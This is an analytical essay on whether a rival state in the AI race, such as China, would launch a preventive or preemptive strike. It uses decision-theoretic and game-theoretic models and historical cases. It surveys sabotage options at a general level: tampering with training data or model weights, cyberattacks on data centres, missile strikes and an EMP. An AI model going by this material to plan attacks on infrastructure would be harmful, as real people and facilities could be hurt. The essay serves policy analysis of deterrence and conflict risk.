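# Judging Whether a Rival in the AI Race Would Strike First: Calculation or Belief That Conflict Is Unavoidable

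## What a first move is, and the two motives behind it

States have often attacked a rival to stop it from growing too strong, or because they thought it was about to attack them. Writers on strategy now ask whether the race to build advanced artificial intelligence, which the United States and China lead, could also end in an attack. An analyst usually faces this question when her own government (country A) sees a rival (country B) nearing a major advance in AI, or when A's own laboratories are nearing one and A fears that B has noticed. In both cases, A needs to know whether B would act first, and why.

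Both sides worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. Definitions vary somewhat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for AGI at the level of the most competent humans. The political scientist Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), adds that the system must be able to improve itself autonomously. Strategists fear self-improvement in particular, because a system that builds its own successor could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. A lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position is called a decisive strategic advantage.

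Nobody knows whether AI can deliver such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the capabilities behind it speculative and points out that the holder would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against a state that deploys its nuclear forces well. But B will act on what it believes, so it could go to war over an advantage that would never have existed.

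### What counts as a first move

A first move is any action a state or company takes to forestall a rival: sabotage, a military attack, or deploying its own AI system early.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) arranges the hostile options as a ladder. Covert sabotage is near the bottom. An insider tampers with the training data or the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), or hackers quietly degrade the training process so that the finished system performs poorly. The victim may blame bad luck, because training runs are hard to predict even without interference. Higher up are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or the power plant that supplies it, then missile strikes on the data centre, then wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The paper proposes that the threat of such attacks should deter any bid for AI dominance,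 an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

States have done much of this before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Mueller's list of possible targets in an AI race includes data centres, chip factories, electricity supply, and people, from researchers to investors, whom an attacker might threaten or kill. He also separates these acts by how outrageous they are and by how easily the victim can tell who did it. Both affect what an attacker risks by moving first. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might corrupt a training run without ever being held responsible.

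*Superintelligence Strategy* puts espionage on the bottom rung of its ladder, but theft alone does not prevent anything. It may suggest that B has decided against a first move. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy in which China lets the Americans reach AGI first, copies the result, and expects to use it better. A government with that plan would want American research to succeed.

In early deployment, B rushes to finish its own system, skips some of the safety testing, and puts the system to work before A can do the same. Because this requires no attack, it is the first move most readily open to a company, which has competitors but no weapons. The danger is that B loses control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials who think the same way about AI might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control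 to avoid falling behind.

### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means striking because one believes the other side is about to attack, as when B sees A fuelling missiles and fires first. Prevention means striking now because one expects to be weaker, and in danger, later, as when B wrecks a training run that might give A the upper hand in two years. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy traces the preventive motive to leaders' perception that their military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of what the decline will bring. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a merely preventive one usually is not.

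Writers on AI use "preventive" and "preemptive" loosely. *Superintelligence Strategy* defines MAIM by "preventive sabotage" and elsewhere warns that a government AI project would be open to "preemptive attack", though in both places the attacker fears a future imbalance. Economists say a firm preempts a competitor when it invests first, and some papers on the AI race follow this third usage. Most of the first moves that people worry about in the AI race are preventive in the strict sense. They would be closer to preemption if B had evidence that A's systems were already improving themselves rapidly, because the danger would then be weeks away. Rendall and colleagues think B would be especially likely to risk a war in that situation.

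The side that is ahead can also strike preventively. Mueller allows that a state that had already built AGI might attack to preserve its lead, so an analyst cannot rule out a preventive strike by B just because B is ahead.

B might fight even though a negotiated settlement would spare both sides the damage of war. The standard explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because the side that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains that a declining state may prefer a destructive war now, on good terms, to a peaceful settlement later on bad ones. In a later commentary, Levy counts this as one of only two or three ways rational states come to war.

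### Two motives

B has a *calculated* motive for moving first when it thinks peace is possible but expects to gain more by acting than by waiting. Suppose its intelligence service finds a cheap and deniable way to spoil A's next training run. B's leaders want A to be two years further behind and see an opportunity, though they do not think A plans to crush them.

B moves first from a *desperate* motive when it believes that conflict or subjugation is coming whatever it does. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which "strategic desperation" led to launch a disastrous war. He finds it plausible that Chinese leaders who faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel something similar. Patell and Guest call the fear behind this motive a fear of "trampling", meaning that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would use it to end another country's existence as a sovereign state. They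 write that leaders who expected this could see even the risk of nuclear escalation as worth taking.

A rival can reason well or badly whether it strikes from calculation or from desperation. A government that is certain it will be destroyed if it waits, and gives itself one chance in five if it strikes, reasons correctly when it strikes. Its mistake, if it made one, was coming to believe that waiting is fatal. A calculating government may overrate its hackers or underrate the retaliation. Mueller observes that major wars usually result in good part from poor decisions by clever leaders who had reasonably good information. So A learns very little about whether B will attack from an assurance that B's leaders are rational.

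### A simple decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic shows how the two motives differ. It is an illustration and not a published result. Its nearest relative is Levy's hypothesis that the preventive motive grows with the expected rate of decline, the expected margin of inferiority and the probability of a future war. The rule needs four quantities, each of them as B's leaders see it:

- *q* is the chance that A will attack or dominate B if B does nothing.
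- *L* is B's loss if that happens.
- *p* is the chance that a strike prevents it.
- *K* is the cost of striking, A's retaliation included.

If B waits, its expected loss is *qL*. If B strikes, it pays *K* for certain, and with probability 1 − *p* the strike fails and leaves B facing the same danger as before. The expected cost of striking is therefore *K* + (1 − *p*)*qL*. Striking looks better when

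*K* + (1 − *p*)*qL* < *qL*, which simplifies to *pqL* > *K*.

Dividing by *pL* gives *q* > *K*/(*pL*). The right-hand side is B's strike threshold. If the probability of being attacked or dominated is higher than this, moving first looks better to B than waiting.

With invented values of 100 for *L*, 20 for *K* and one half for *p*, the threshold is 40%. If B's leaders put the chance of attack or domination at 30%, they wait.

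Two different events could change their minds. One is that B's hackers find a better way in, which raises *p* to 0.8 and lowers the threshold to 25%. B then strikes, although its opinion of A hasn't changed. This is the calculated motive, and it depends mainly on *p* and *K*. The other is that B's arsenal stays the same but its leaders become convinced that A means to subjugate them, which raises *q* from 30% to 90%. B strikes in this case too, but from something close to desperation, and this motive depends on *q* and *L*.

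In the desperate case, where *q* reaches 1, the condition simplifies to *p* > *K*/*L*, so with the numbers above B will accept a one-in-five chance of success. If its leaders think domination would be ten times worse than those numbers assume, *L* is 1,000 and one chance in fifty is enough. A desperate rival may therefore attack despite poor military prospects. A's analysts could reasonably rule out an attack by a calculating rival on the basis of those prospects, but it would be dangerous to do so if the rival is desperate.

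Patell and Guest break *q* into whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether A is on track to get one, and whether A would use it to trample B. If B gives even odds at each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of being trampled is one in eight, far below the 40% threshold. B has to be fairly sure of all three before this fear alone can push it over the threshold. Opinions differ widely on how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest put *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the range and *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, at the low end.

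The rule assumes that a failed strike makes A no more hostile than before, which makes striking look more attractive than it is. It also assumes that B chooses only once. In practice B can wait and strike next year, and will prefer to unless it expects *p* to fall in the meantime, perhaps because A is hardening its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues have this in mind when they write that rivals may act "before their window closes".

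The same arithmetic applies to early deployment. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who race to deploy AGI when a failure would ruin both of them, whoever caused it. In this model, even a very large catastrophe does not make them stop. In terms of the rule, if *r* is the chance of ruin and *D* is the resulting loss, B expects to lose *rD* whether it deploys or waits while A deploys. The term therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, however large *D* is. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and he finds that the region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

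This result depends on the assumption that A will deploy whether or not B waits, and at the same risk. If A would be more careful when B waits, *r* would be lower in that case and the term would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He attributes the difference to timing, because their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and assume the opponent will accelerate. That assumption is very close to the desperate belief, even though his players calculate perfectly well.

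### Why the diagnosis matters

A threat of retaliation works by raising *K*. Suppose a calculating B has *p* at 0.8, *q* at 0.3, *L* at 100 and *K* at 20. A strike is worth 24 to B, which is more than *K*, so B strikes. If A's threat raises *K* to 30, B waits. B still waits if the threat also worsens relations slightly and *q* rises to 0.35, since the strike is then worth only 28.

If B instead has a weaker weapon and a much darker view of A, with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.7, a strike is worth 28, and the same threat ought to stop it. But B already suspects that A is preparing to crush it, and A is now describing how it would do so. If *q* rises to 0.9, the strike is worth 36 and B goes ahead. The threat has confirmed the fear it was meant to restrain, a form of what political scientists call the security dilemma. Deterrence is also difficult because punishment works only by adding to what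 B expects to suffer, and A has little left to threaten if B's government expects to lose everything by waiting.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and reassure an opportunist. Mueller mentions the idea that a leading state might deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack, to show rivals that they could punish it if it misbehaved. This could lower *q* if B is frightened, and Patell and Guest stress that reassurance only has to bring B back under its threshold. But if B is an opportunist, the same exposure raises *p* and invites the attack.

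Few governments will act from only one of these motives. B's generals may be sure that war is coming while its finance ministry is calculating what a war would cost, and the same leader may shift from one motive to the other within months. A's analysts therefore have to estimate all four quantities as B sees them. They can't infer *q* from A's own intentions, because B cannot see those intentions.

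## Estimating whether a first strike would pay

Two works of political science explain why a calculating rival's sums can ever favour war, which destroys things that both sides would rather keep.

### Why full information does not prevent war

Fighting causes losses, so for almost any war there is a settlement that both sides would have preferred. If A and B would each lose 10 by fighting over something worth 100, they save 20 between them by dividing it peacefully. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a settlement. One answer was that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. Another was the commitment problem, which can arise even when neither side has secrets. Robert Powell generalised this second answer in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006)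 and traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

In an invented example, A and B dispute something that yields 50 this year and 50 next year. Each side would lose 10 by fighting a war, and the winner would keep all the remaining yield. B has a 70% chance of winning a war today but, because A is growing stronger, will have only a 20% chance next year. Both governments know all of this.

If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. If it waits, it will be very weak next year, and fighting then would bring it 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 0, so A can offer it next to nothing and B will have to accept. Even if A gives B everything this year to keep the peace, B gets only 50, which is less than the 60 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

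A expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from this war. A deal that gave B 70 and A 30 over the two years would therefore leave both better off. But to honour the deal, A would have to hand over 20 next year, when B could no longer force it to, and B can see this in advance. Better intelligence or more open diplomacy would not help, because neither side has misread the other.

Whether B attacks depends heavily on the size of the shift. If B's chance of winning fell only to 50%, fighting next year would be worth 15 to B, so A would have to offer at least that much. B could then get up to 65 from peace, so it would wait. A higher cost of war can also make B wait. If war cost each side 25, fighting now would bring B only 45, less than the 50 that A can offer. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) derives both tendencies from a formal model. In that model, war becomes inevitable when its cost to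 the declining power is low enough, and the incentive for it disappears when the cost is high enough.

An AI system that could build its own successor might cause a larger and faster shift in power than any in these models, and A has no obvious way to bind itself in advance. But Game Theory 101 points out that states reach a settlement once the shift is over, however bad it is for the loser, so the danger is temporary. B's incentive to strike should therefore be strongest before A's breakthrough.

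### The threshold in numbers

To apply the strike threshold from the previous section, *K*/(*pL*), an analyst would have to estimate *K*, *p* and *L*. Suppose *L*, B's loss if A dominates it, is 100, and *p*, the chance that a strike prevents this, is 0.5. If *K*, what B loses by striking, is 30, the threshold is 0.6, so B attacks when it puts the chance of being attacked or dominated above 60%. If *K* is 60, the threshold is 1.2, and because no probability is greater than 1, no belief about A's intentions could justify the attack.

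Varying *p* as well, with *L* still at 100, gives these thresholds:

| Chance that a strike works (*p*) | Threshold if *K* = 30 | Threshold if *K* = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Halving *p* raises the threshold exactly as much as doubling *K*, so A can get the same protection from sturdier data centres as from a more severe threat. If B's leaders think domination would be twice as bad, *L* doubles and every figure in the table halves. The strike that no belief could justify then becomes worthwhile at 60%.

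The rule mostly helps an analyst see which of her uncertainties matter. These figures are not a forecast. If she can say only that *p* lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and *K* between 30 and 60, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.375 to 2, a range compatible with almost any conclusion.

Burdette and Demelash's study for RAND, an American research institute, uses very similar quantities. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables: the character of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The first variable corresponds roughly to *L* and part of *q*, the second to *p*, and the third to *K*. The fourth is the desperate motive, discussed in the next section.

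### What B would lose by waiting

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has made the most explicit attempt to put probabilities on an attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, casts the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker, and divides the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power.
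2. If so, China will attack American AI development and set it back by at least six months.
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

Delaney puts the probability of the first claim at about 70%. In its favour, he argues that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do AI research themselves, and that China would probably notice because its intelligence services are good, American laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the acceleration would probably take months or years. He adds that an American superintelligence that escaped human control would be no better for China than one that obeyed Washington.

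His counterpoints concern how Beijing would interpret the evidence. Influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might be watching the wrong research. Even if spies report what a laboratory has built, they can't report how it will affect the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers who lack concrete evidence to dismiss the idea as science fiction. A government that thinks this way sets *q* near zero and has no reason to strike.

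B may also think that it could survive A's lead because nuclear deterrence would still hold. Fearon argues in his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that, to undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to give its owner either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of components would have to work in an operation nobody could rehearse, and Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate its chance of success.

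The defender has many countermeasures. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. It can also smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities beforehand, which a missile shield would not stop. Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do for a weak state. Its economy is minuscule beside America's, but its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has not given Washington any noticeable power to coerce it.

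If B's planners accept this argument, *L* is much smaller than the loss of their state. With *L* at 40, *p* at 0.5 and *K* at 30, the threshold is 1.5, so B has no reason to strike. B may also think A's advantage would be temporary, as Patell and Guest suggest, because it expects to catch up in AI or gain some other strategic advantage.

Fearon names several limits to his argument. It applies only to states with well-deployed nuclear forces. AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against an arsenal that has not yet adapted, and the scramble to adapt would create further dangers. He thinks a premeditated nuclear strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack. His argument also restrains B only if B's planners believe it. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, warns that a state that thought its deterrent was about to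 fail might feel an "imperative to strike first".

### What a strike would achieve

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that attacks on AI projects would accomplish much. A cyberattack might not stop the work. The victim could rebuild a ruined data centre or move the training run elsewhere. It could also put the machines underground, or spread the training over many sites, which would leave the attacker no single target worth hitting. Wildeford and Delaney don't estimate the delay B could expect from an attack, but their argument implies it could be short.

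A short delay may be worth little. For B, *p* is the chance that an attack does serious damage multiplied by the chance that the resulting delay is long enough to remove the danger. If these are 0.8 and 0.3, *p* is only 0.24. With *K* at 30, the threshold is then 1.25, so the attack isn't worth making even if B's hackers are excellent.

The value of a delay depends on how far behind the attacker is and how fast AI is improving. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. If that gap persisted, the six-month setback in Delaney's second claim would bring China roughly level, provided that American retaliation did not set back China's own programme. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, defending *Superintelligence Strategy*, argued that once AI systems are automating AI research, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability.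 On that view, even a few months could matter a great deal to B if it struck at the right moment.

Delaney himself gives several reasons to think *p* could be high. The chips used for advanced AI are in a few large sites that an attacker could sabotage or destroy quite easily. Moving them somewhere safer would take the United States time and money, and China might catch up in the meantime. China could also plant malicious code in a training run, or just claim to have done so, and the Americans might then hesitate to trust their own model with military work. The most extreme option he lists is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the continent and could set AI development back by years.

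B's own estimate of *p* may be too high. According to lecture notes on the causes of war from MIT OpenCourseWare, real advantages from moving first are very rare, but states often think they have one. An analyst in A who knows that her country's data centres are well protected should ask whether B knows it too, because a secret defence won't discourage an attack, even if it limits the damage. In the passages that Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, and B's satellites could see at least some of these protections.

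### What a strike would cost

Delaney's list of possible attacks resembles the ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* but adds assassinations and nuclear weapons. Severe attacks are likely to do more damage, but they also have a higher *K*, and a calculating rival would look for the attack with the lowest threshold. Suppose a cyberattack has a *p* of 0.3 and a *K* of 10, while a missile strike has a *p* of 0.8 and a *K* of 80. With *L* at 100, the threshold is 0.33 for the cyberattack and 1.0 for the missile strike, so the rival would prefer the cyberattack. Delaney also thinks China is more likely to use the milder methods.

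Missiles are a particularly poor choice for China. Delaney notes that China apparently cannot fire its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and the DF-5B, in a way that shows the Americans that the warheads are conventional. Washington would have to decide within minutes whether a nuclear attack was under way. Cyberattacks carry some of the same risk. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

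Delaney puts the probability of his second claim, that China would attack, at about 60%. He thinks a government will take very large risks to survive, and that China would not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty. Besides the risk of escalation, three things weigh against the claim. China may expect to copy American systems quickly enough to stay close. Attacks on civilian AI projects, other than cyberattacks, are far outside international norms. And AI development has no equivalent of a first nuclear test, so the United States could advance in small steps, none of which looks like the moment to attack. Delaney replies to this last point that China could begin with small acts of sabotage, which would show the Americans roughly where its limits were.

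*K* also depends on how B expects A to respond, the subject of Delaney's third claim. He puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60%. The American public wants to avoid a nuclear war and has no strong wish to dominate the world, and a China worried enough to attack might well agree to limit its own programme. But American leaders might see concessions as weakness, or take Chinese threats for bluffs, since China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

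B's estimate of how likely A is to back down can decide whether B strikes. Suppose B would lose 20 by striking if A backs down and 120 if A escalates. If B thinks there is a 60% chance that A will back down, its expected loss is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 120 = 60. At 90% it is 30. These are the two values of *K* in the table above. With *p* at 0.5, B would never strike if *K* is 60, but would strike at a threshold of 0.6 if *K* is 30.

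### When both sides can strike

The rule treats the danger from A as fixed, but A is making similar calculations about B. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

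Some invented payoffs (not Root's) show why. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both commit sabotage, each gets 1. Sabotage gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore choose it and get 1 each, though they could have had 3.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then the option of a preemptive strike. He finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable. The finding about repeated play is surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation by giving a state a reason not to cheat a rival it expects to meet again.

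The same invented payoffs can illustrate how these additions could work together. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again, and let *c* be the chance that the game continues for another round. Cooperation is worth 3/(1 − *c*) in total. Cheating is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + *c*/(1 − *c*). Cooperation holds if *c* is at least one third, which is not a demanding condition.

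If a wonder weapon raises the one-time gain from cheating to 10, cooperation holds only if *c* is at least seven ninths, or about 78%. Now suppose that either side could end the contest by force, and that both put the chance of this at 30% a round. The game then continues with a probability of at most 70%, which is below that threshold. Cooperation fails even though neither side has become more hostile, because the possibility of a strike makes future cooperation worth less and so weakens the reason for restraint now.

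In his last extension, Root includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's players keep racing towards a shared catastrophe because each assumes that the other will deploy anyway. But if the danger grows with everything both sides do, either side can reduce it by holding back.

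### Why estimates of war differ

Multiplying Delaney's three probabilities gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. The first two alone give a 42% chance of a damaging Chinese attack. That looks very different from the conclusion of Burdette and Demelash, who worked through three scenarios for preventive military action and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, has the same finding.

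Part of the gap arises because they are counting different things. A series of cyberattacks that delayed an American laboratory by seven months would count under Delaney's second claim, though few people would call it a war. An attack that caused no delay would not count, however hard China had tried. His 42% is compatible with a low probability of war if most of the attacks he has in mind are covert. An analyst who quotes any such figure should say which kind of attack it covers.

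The remaining disagreement is about how sudden and lasting the advantage from AI would be. In a passage Clark quotes, Burdette and Demelash write that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first mover's lead to last. Clark concludes that much depends on whether national leaders come to believe in powerful AI at all. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies do, B has time to catch up and little reason to fight.

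Hendrycks and colleagues, at the high end of the range, expect a destabilising advance in AI to raise the odds of great-power conflict. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues instead that AGI would run into the same obstacles that make decisive victory so hard in major wars today, and that preventive conflict should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers agree. That forecast no longer holds if governments come to believe that AGI could overcome those obstacles.

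People who favour a race cannot easily hold a low estimate of what a rival would gain by striking first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing is the belief that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If that is true, and states put survival first, A's rivals have a strong reason to stop A by force. An official in A who argues that his country must win because the winner takes everything should assume that B has heard the same argument.

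Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Their variables suggest some reasons. A state that already has AGI knows what the system can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to risk war based on a forecast. The owner could also use the system in the attack, which would raise *p*, and perhaps to blunt the retaliation, which would lower *K*. However, the owner has less to fear, since losing a monopoly may only restore a rough balance.

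### How the model fits past cases

Nuclear history offers a test. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon and could see that it would not last. Some American officers and officials favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union, both before and after its first nuclear test. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper of April 1950, rejected the idea because it judged that an atomic attack would not make Moscow surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. In the terms of the rule, *p* was low and *K* was very high. NSC-68 added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, a drawback that an analyst using only military data would miss.

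The United States considered the question again when China was close to a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme, without success. A State Department study in 1964 found that a Chinese bomb would not matter enough to justify great political damage or high military risks, which amounts to a low estimate of *L*. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb in October.

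In June 2025 the calculation favoured a strike. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States then bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel had already disabled much of its air defence. Iran responded to the American raid by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. *K* was small by the standards of 1950. American estimates of the gain ranged from a few months' delay in an early leaked report to as much as two years in a later Pentagon assessment. It seems that a strike can attract a government that expects only to buy time, if *K* is small enough.

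The three cases fit the rule, but three is a small sample, and an outsider can always choose values of *L*, *p* and *K* that fit after the event. The cases also count against a simple reading of Burdette and Demelash's finding, because the one state that has held a nuclear monopoly did not go to war to keep it. The AI race looks more like the Soviet case than the Iranian one, since the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

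In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that data centres can be hit in a war and that at least one government regards them as targets. They are not evidence that a state would start a war to stop AI progress, because Iran was already at war.

Being at war changes *K* more than anything else does. Most of *K* comes from the retaliation a strike provokes, and a state already under fire has much less further retaliation to fear. If B's *K* is 60 in peacetime and 10 in wartime, the threshold with *p* at 0.5 and *L* at 100 falls from 1.2 to 0.2. Delaney similarly argues that fighting between China and the United States over Taiwan would make attacks on AI sites on American soil seem less outlandish. An analyst who has ruled out a peacetime strike on A's data centres therefore still has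 to estimate how likely B is to end up at war with A for some other reason.

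## Estimating whether the rival thinks conflict is unavoidable

A government that calls conflict unavoidable may mean "they will attack or dominate us whatever we do", a belief about the rival's intentions that this section calls the *hostility belief*. Or it may mean "our position only gets worse from here", a belief about trends in power that this section calls the *decline belief*. Leaders often hold both and seldom separate them, but an analyst should, because a government that holds only one may still be willing to wait.

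Around 1900, Britain saw that the United States was overtaking it. It did not expect the Americans to use their strength against it, and it settled its disputes with them. In 1939, Stalin thought war with Germany would probably come, but he tried to delay it because the Soviet Union was rearming.

Under the strike rule from the earlier sections, when B strikes depends on how it expects its chance of success to change, as well as on its view of A's intentions. Suppose B is 90% sure that A will attack or dominate it, but not within the next year. If *L* (B's loss in that event) is 100, *K* (the cost of striking) is 20 and *p* (the chance that a strike works) is 0.3, a strike today is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 7. If B's hackers are improving and *p* will be 0.5 next year, a strike will then be worth 25, so B waits. If A is hardening its data centres and *p* will fall to 0.1, a strike next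 year would be worth −11, so B strikes now, even though its view of A's intentions is the same in both cases.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The hostility belief can take hold even when neither side is hostile. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players who understand their predicament could still be driven to attack by fear of each other's fear. He later illustrated the problem with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same thing.

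In a simple game, two rivals each choose whether to strike or wait. If both wait, each gets 3. If both strike, each gets 1. If only one strikes, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither side wants war, because each does better by leaving a peaceful rival alone than by attacking it.

Let *q* be the probability, in B's view, that A will strike. B's expected payoff is 2(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 2 − *q*, if it strikes and 3(1 − *q*) if it waits. Striking is therefore better when 2 − *q* > 3 − 3*q*, or *q* > ½. The same calculation applies to A. Peace lasts if each thinks the other will probably wait, but if each thinks the other will probably strike, both strike, and each will take the other's attack as proof that it was right.

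Even when both sides prefer peace, *q* can exceed one half because B does not know what kind of government it faces. Suppose that 20% of the governments A might be would always strike. The other 80% fall into four equal groups, which would strike once they put the risk of being attacked above 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75 respectively. A is equally unsure about B.

| Risk of attack so far | Threshold of the next group | Risk once that group strikes |
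|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.15 | 40% |
| 40% | 0.35 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.55 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.75 | 100% |

Only one in five possible governments is an aggressor, but the rest end up attacking too. Even a government with a threshold of 0.75 attacks. With the other payoffs unchanged, such a government values peace at 5, two and a half times what it would get by striking first.

A small change in one threshold can also break the chain. If the group with a threshold of 0.35 had one of 0.45 instead, the risk would stop at 40%. No intelligence service can measure thresholds in a foreign cabinet that precisely, so an analyst who thinks A and B are caught in this kind of fear should give a wide range for *q*.

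### How few aggressors it takes

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, proved how far such a chain can go. In their model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to buy new weapons, and each knows only its own cost of arming. For almost every government, the best outcome is that neither side arms, and the worst is to be unarmed while the other arms. A few have costs so low that they arm whatever the other does.

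In an invented example, a government loses 10 if it is caught unarmed and gains 1 if it alone has the new weapons. The cost of arming is spread evenly across governments between 0 and 9. The one in nine with costs below 1 arm whatever they expect their rival to do. Since any rival then has at least a one-in-nine chance of arming, governments with costs below 2 arm too. That raises the chance to two in nine, so governments with costs below 3 also arm, and so on until everybody arms. If having the only new weapons is worth just 0.1, about 1% of governments arm regardless, and the same process still leads all the others to arm.

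Let *d* be the loss from being caught unarmed. Under the theorem, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the aggressors are, if for every cost *c* the share of governments with costs up to *c* is at least *c*/*d*. If low-cost governments are scarcer than that and the temptation to arm is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments hold back. A second theorem shows that when aggressors are rare enough, talk can cut the probability of an arms race to almost zero, even if nobody can enforce promises.

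The chain of fear needs considerable uncertainty. Baliga and Sjöström note that it cannot start if both governments know the preferences of one of them, and that it also fails if each is nearly sure of the other's costs. An earlier model by Andrew Kydd had only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking, and when greedy states were rare, the others had no reason to arm. Fear spreads through the governments in between, which are a little nervous or a little tempted.

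Baliga and Sjöström allow that their players could be choosing whether to attack, but warn that a large advantage from striking first may make them want to strike even a peaceful rival. In the game above, this would happen if the payoff for striking first were 4. B would then be an opportunist, and the result about talk would no longer apply.

### Temptation and fear in one model

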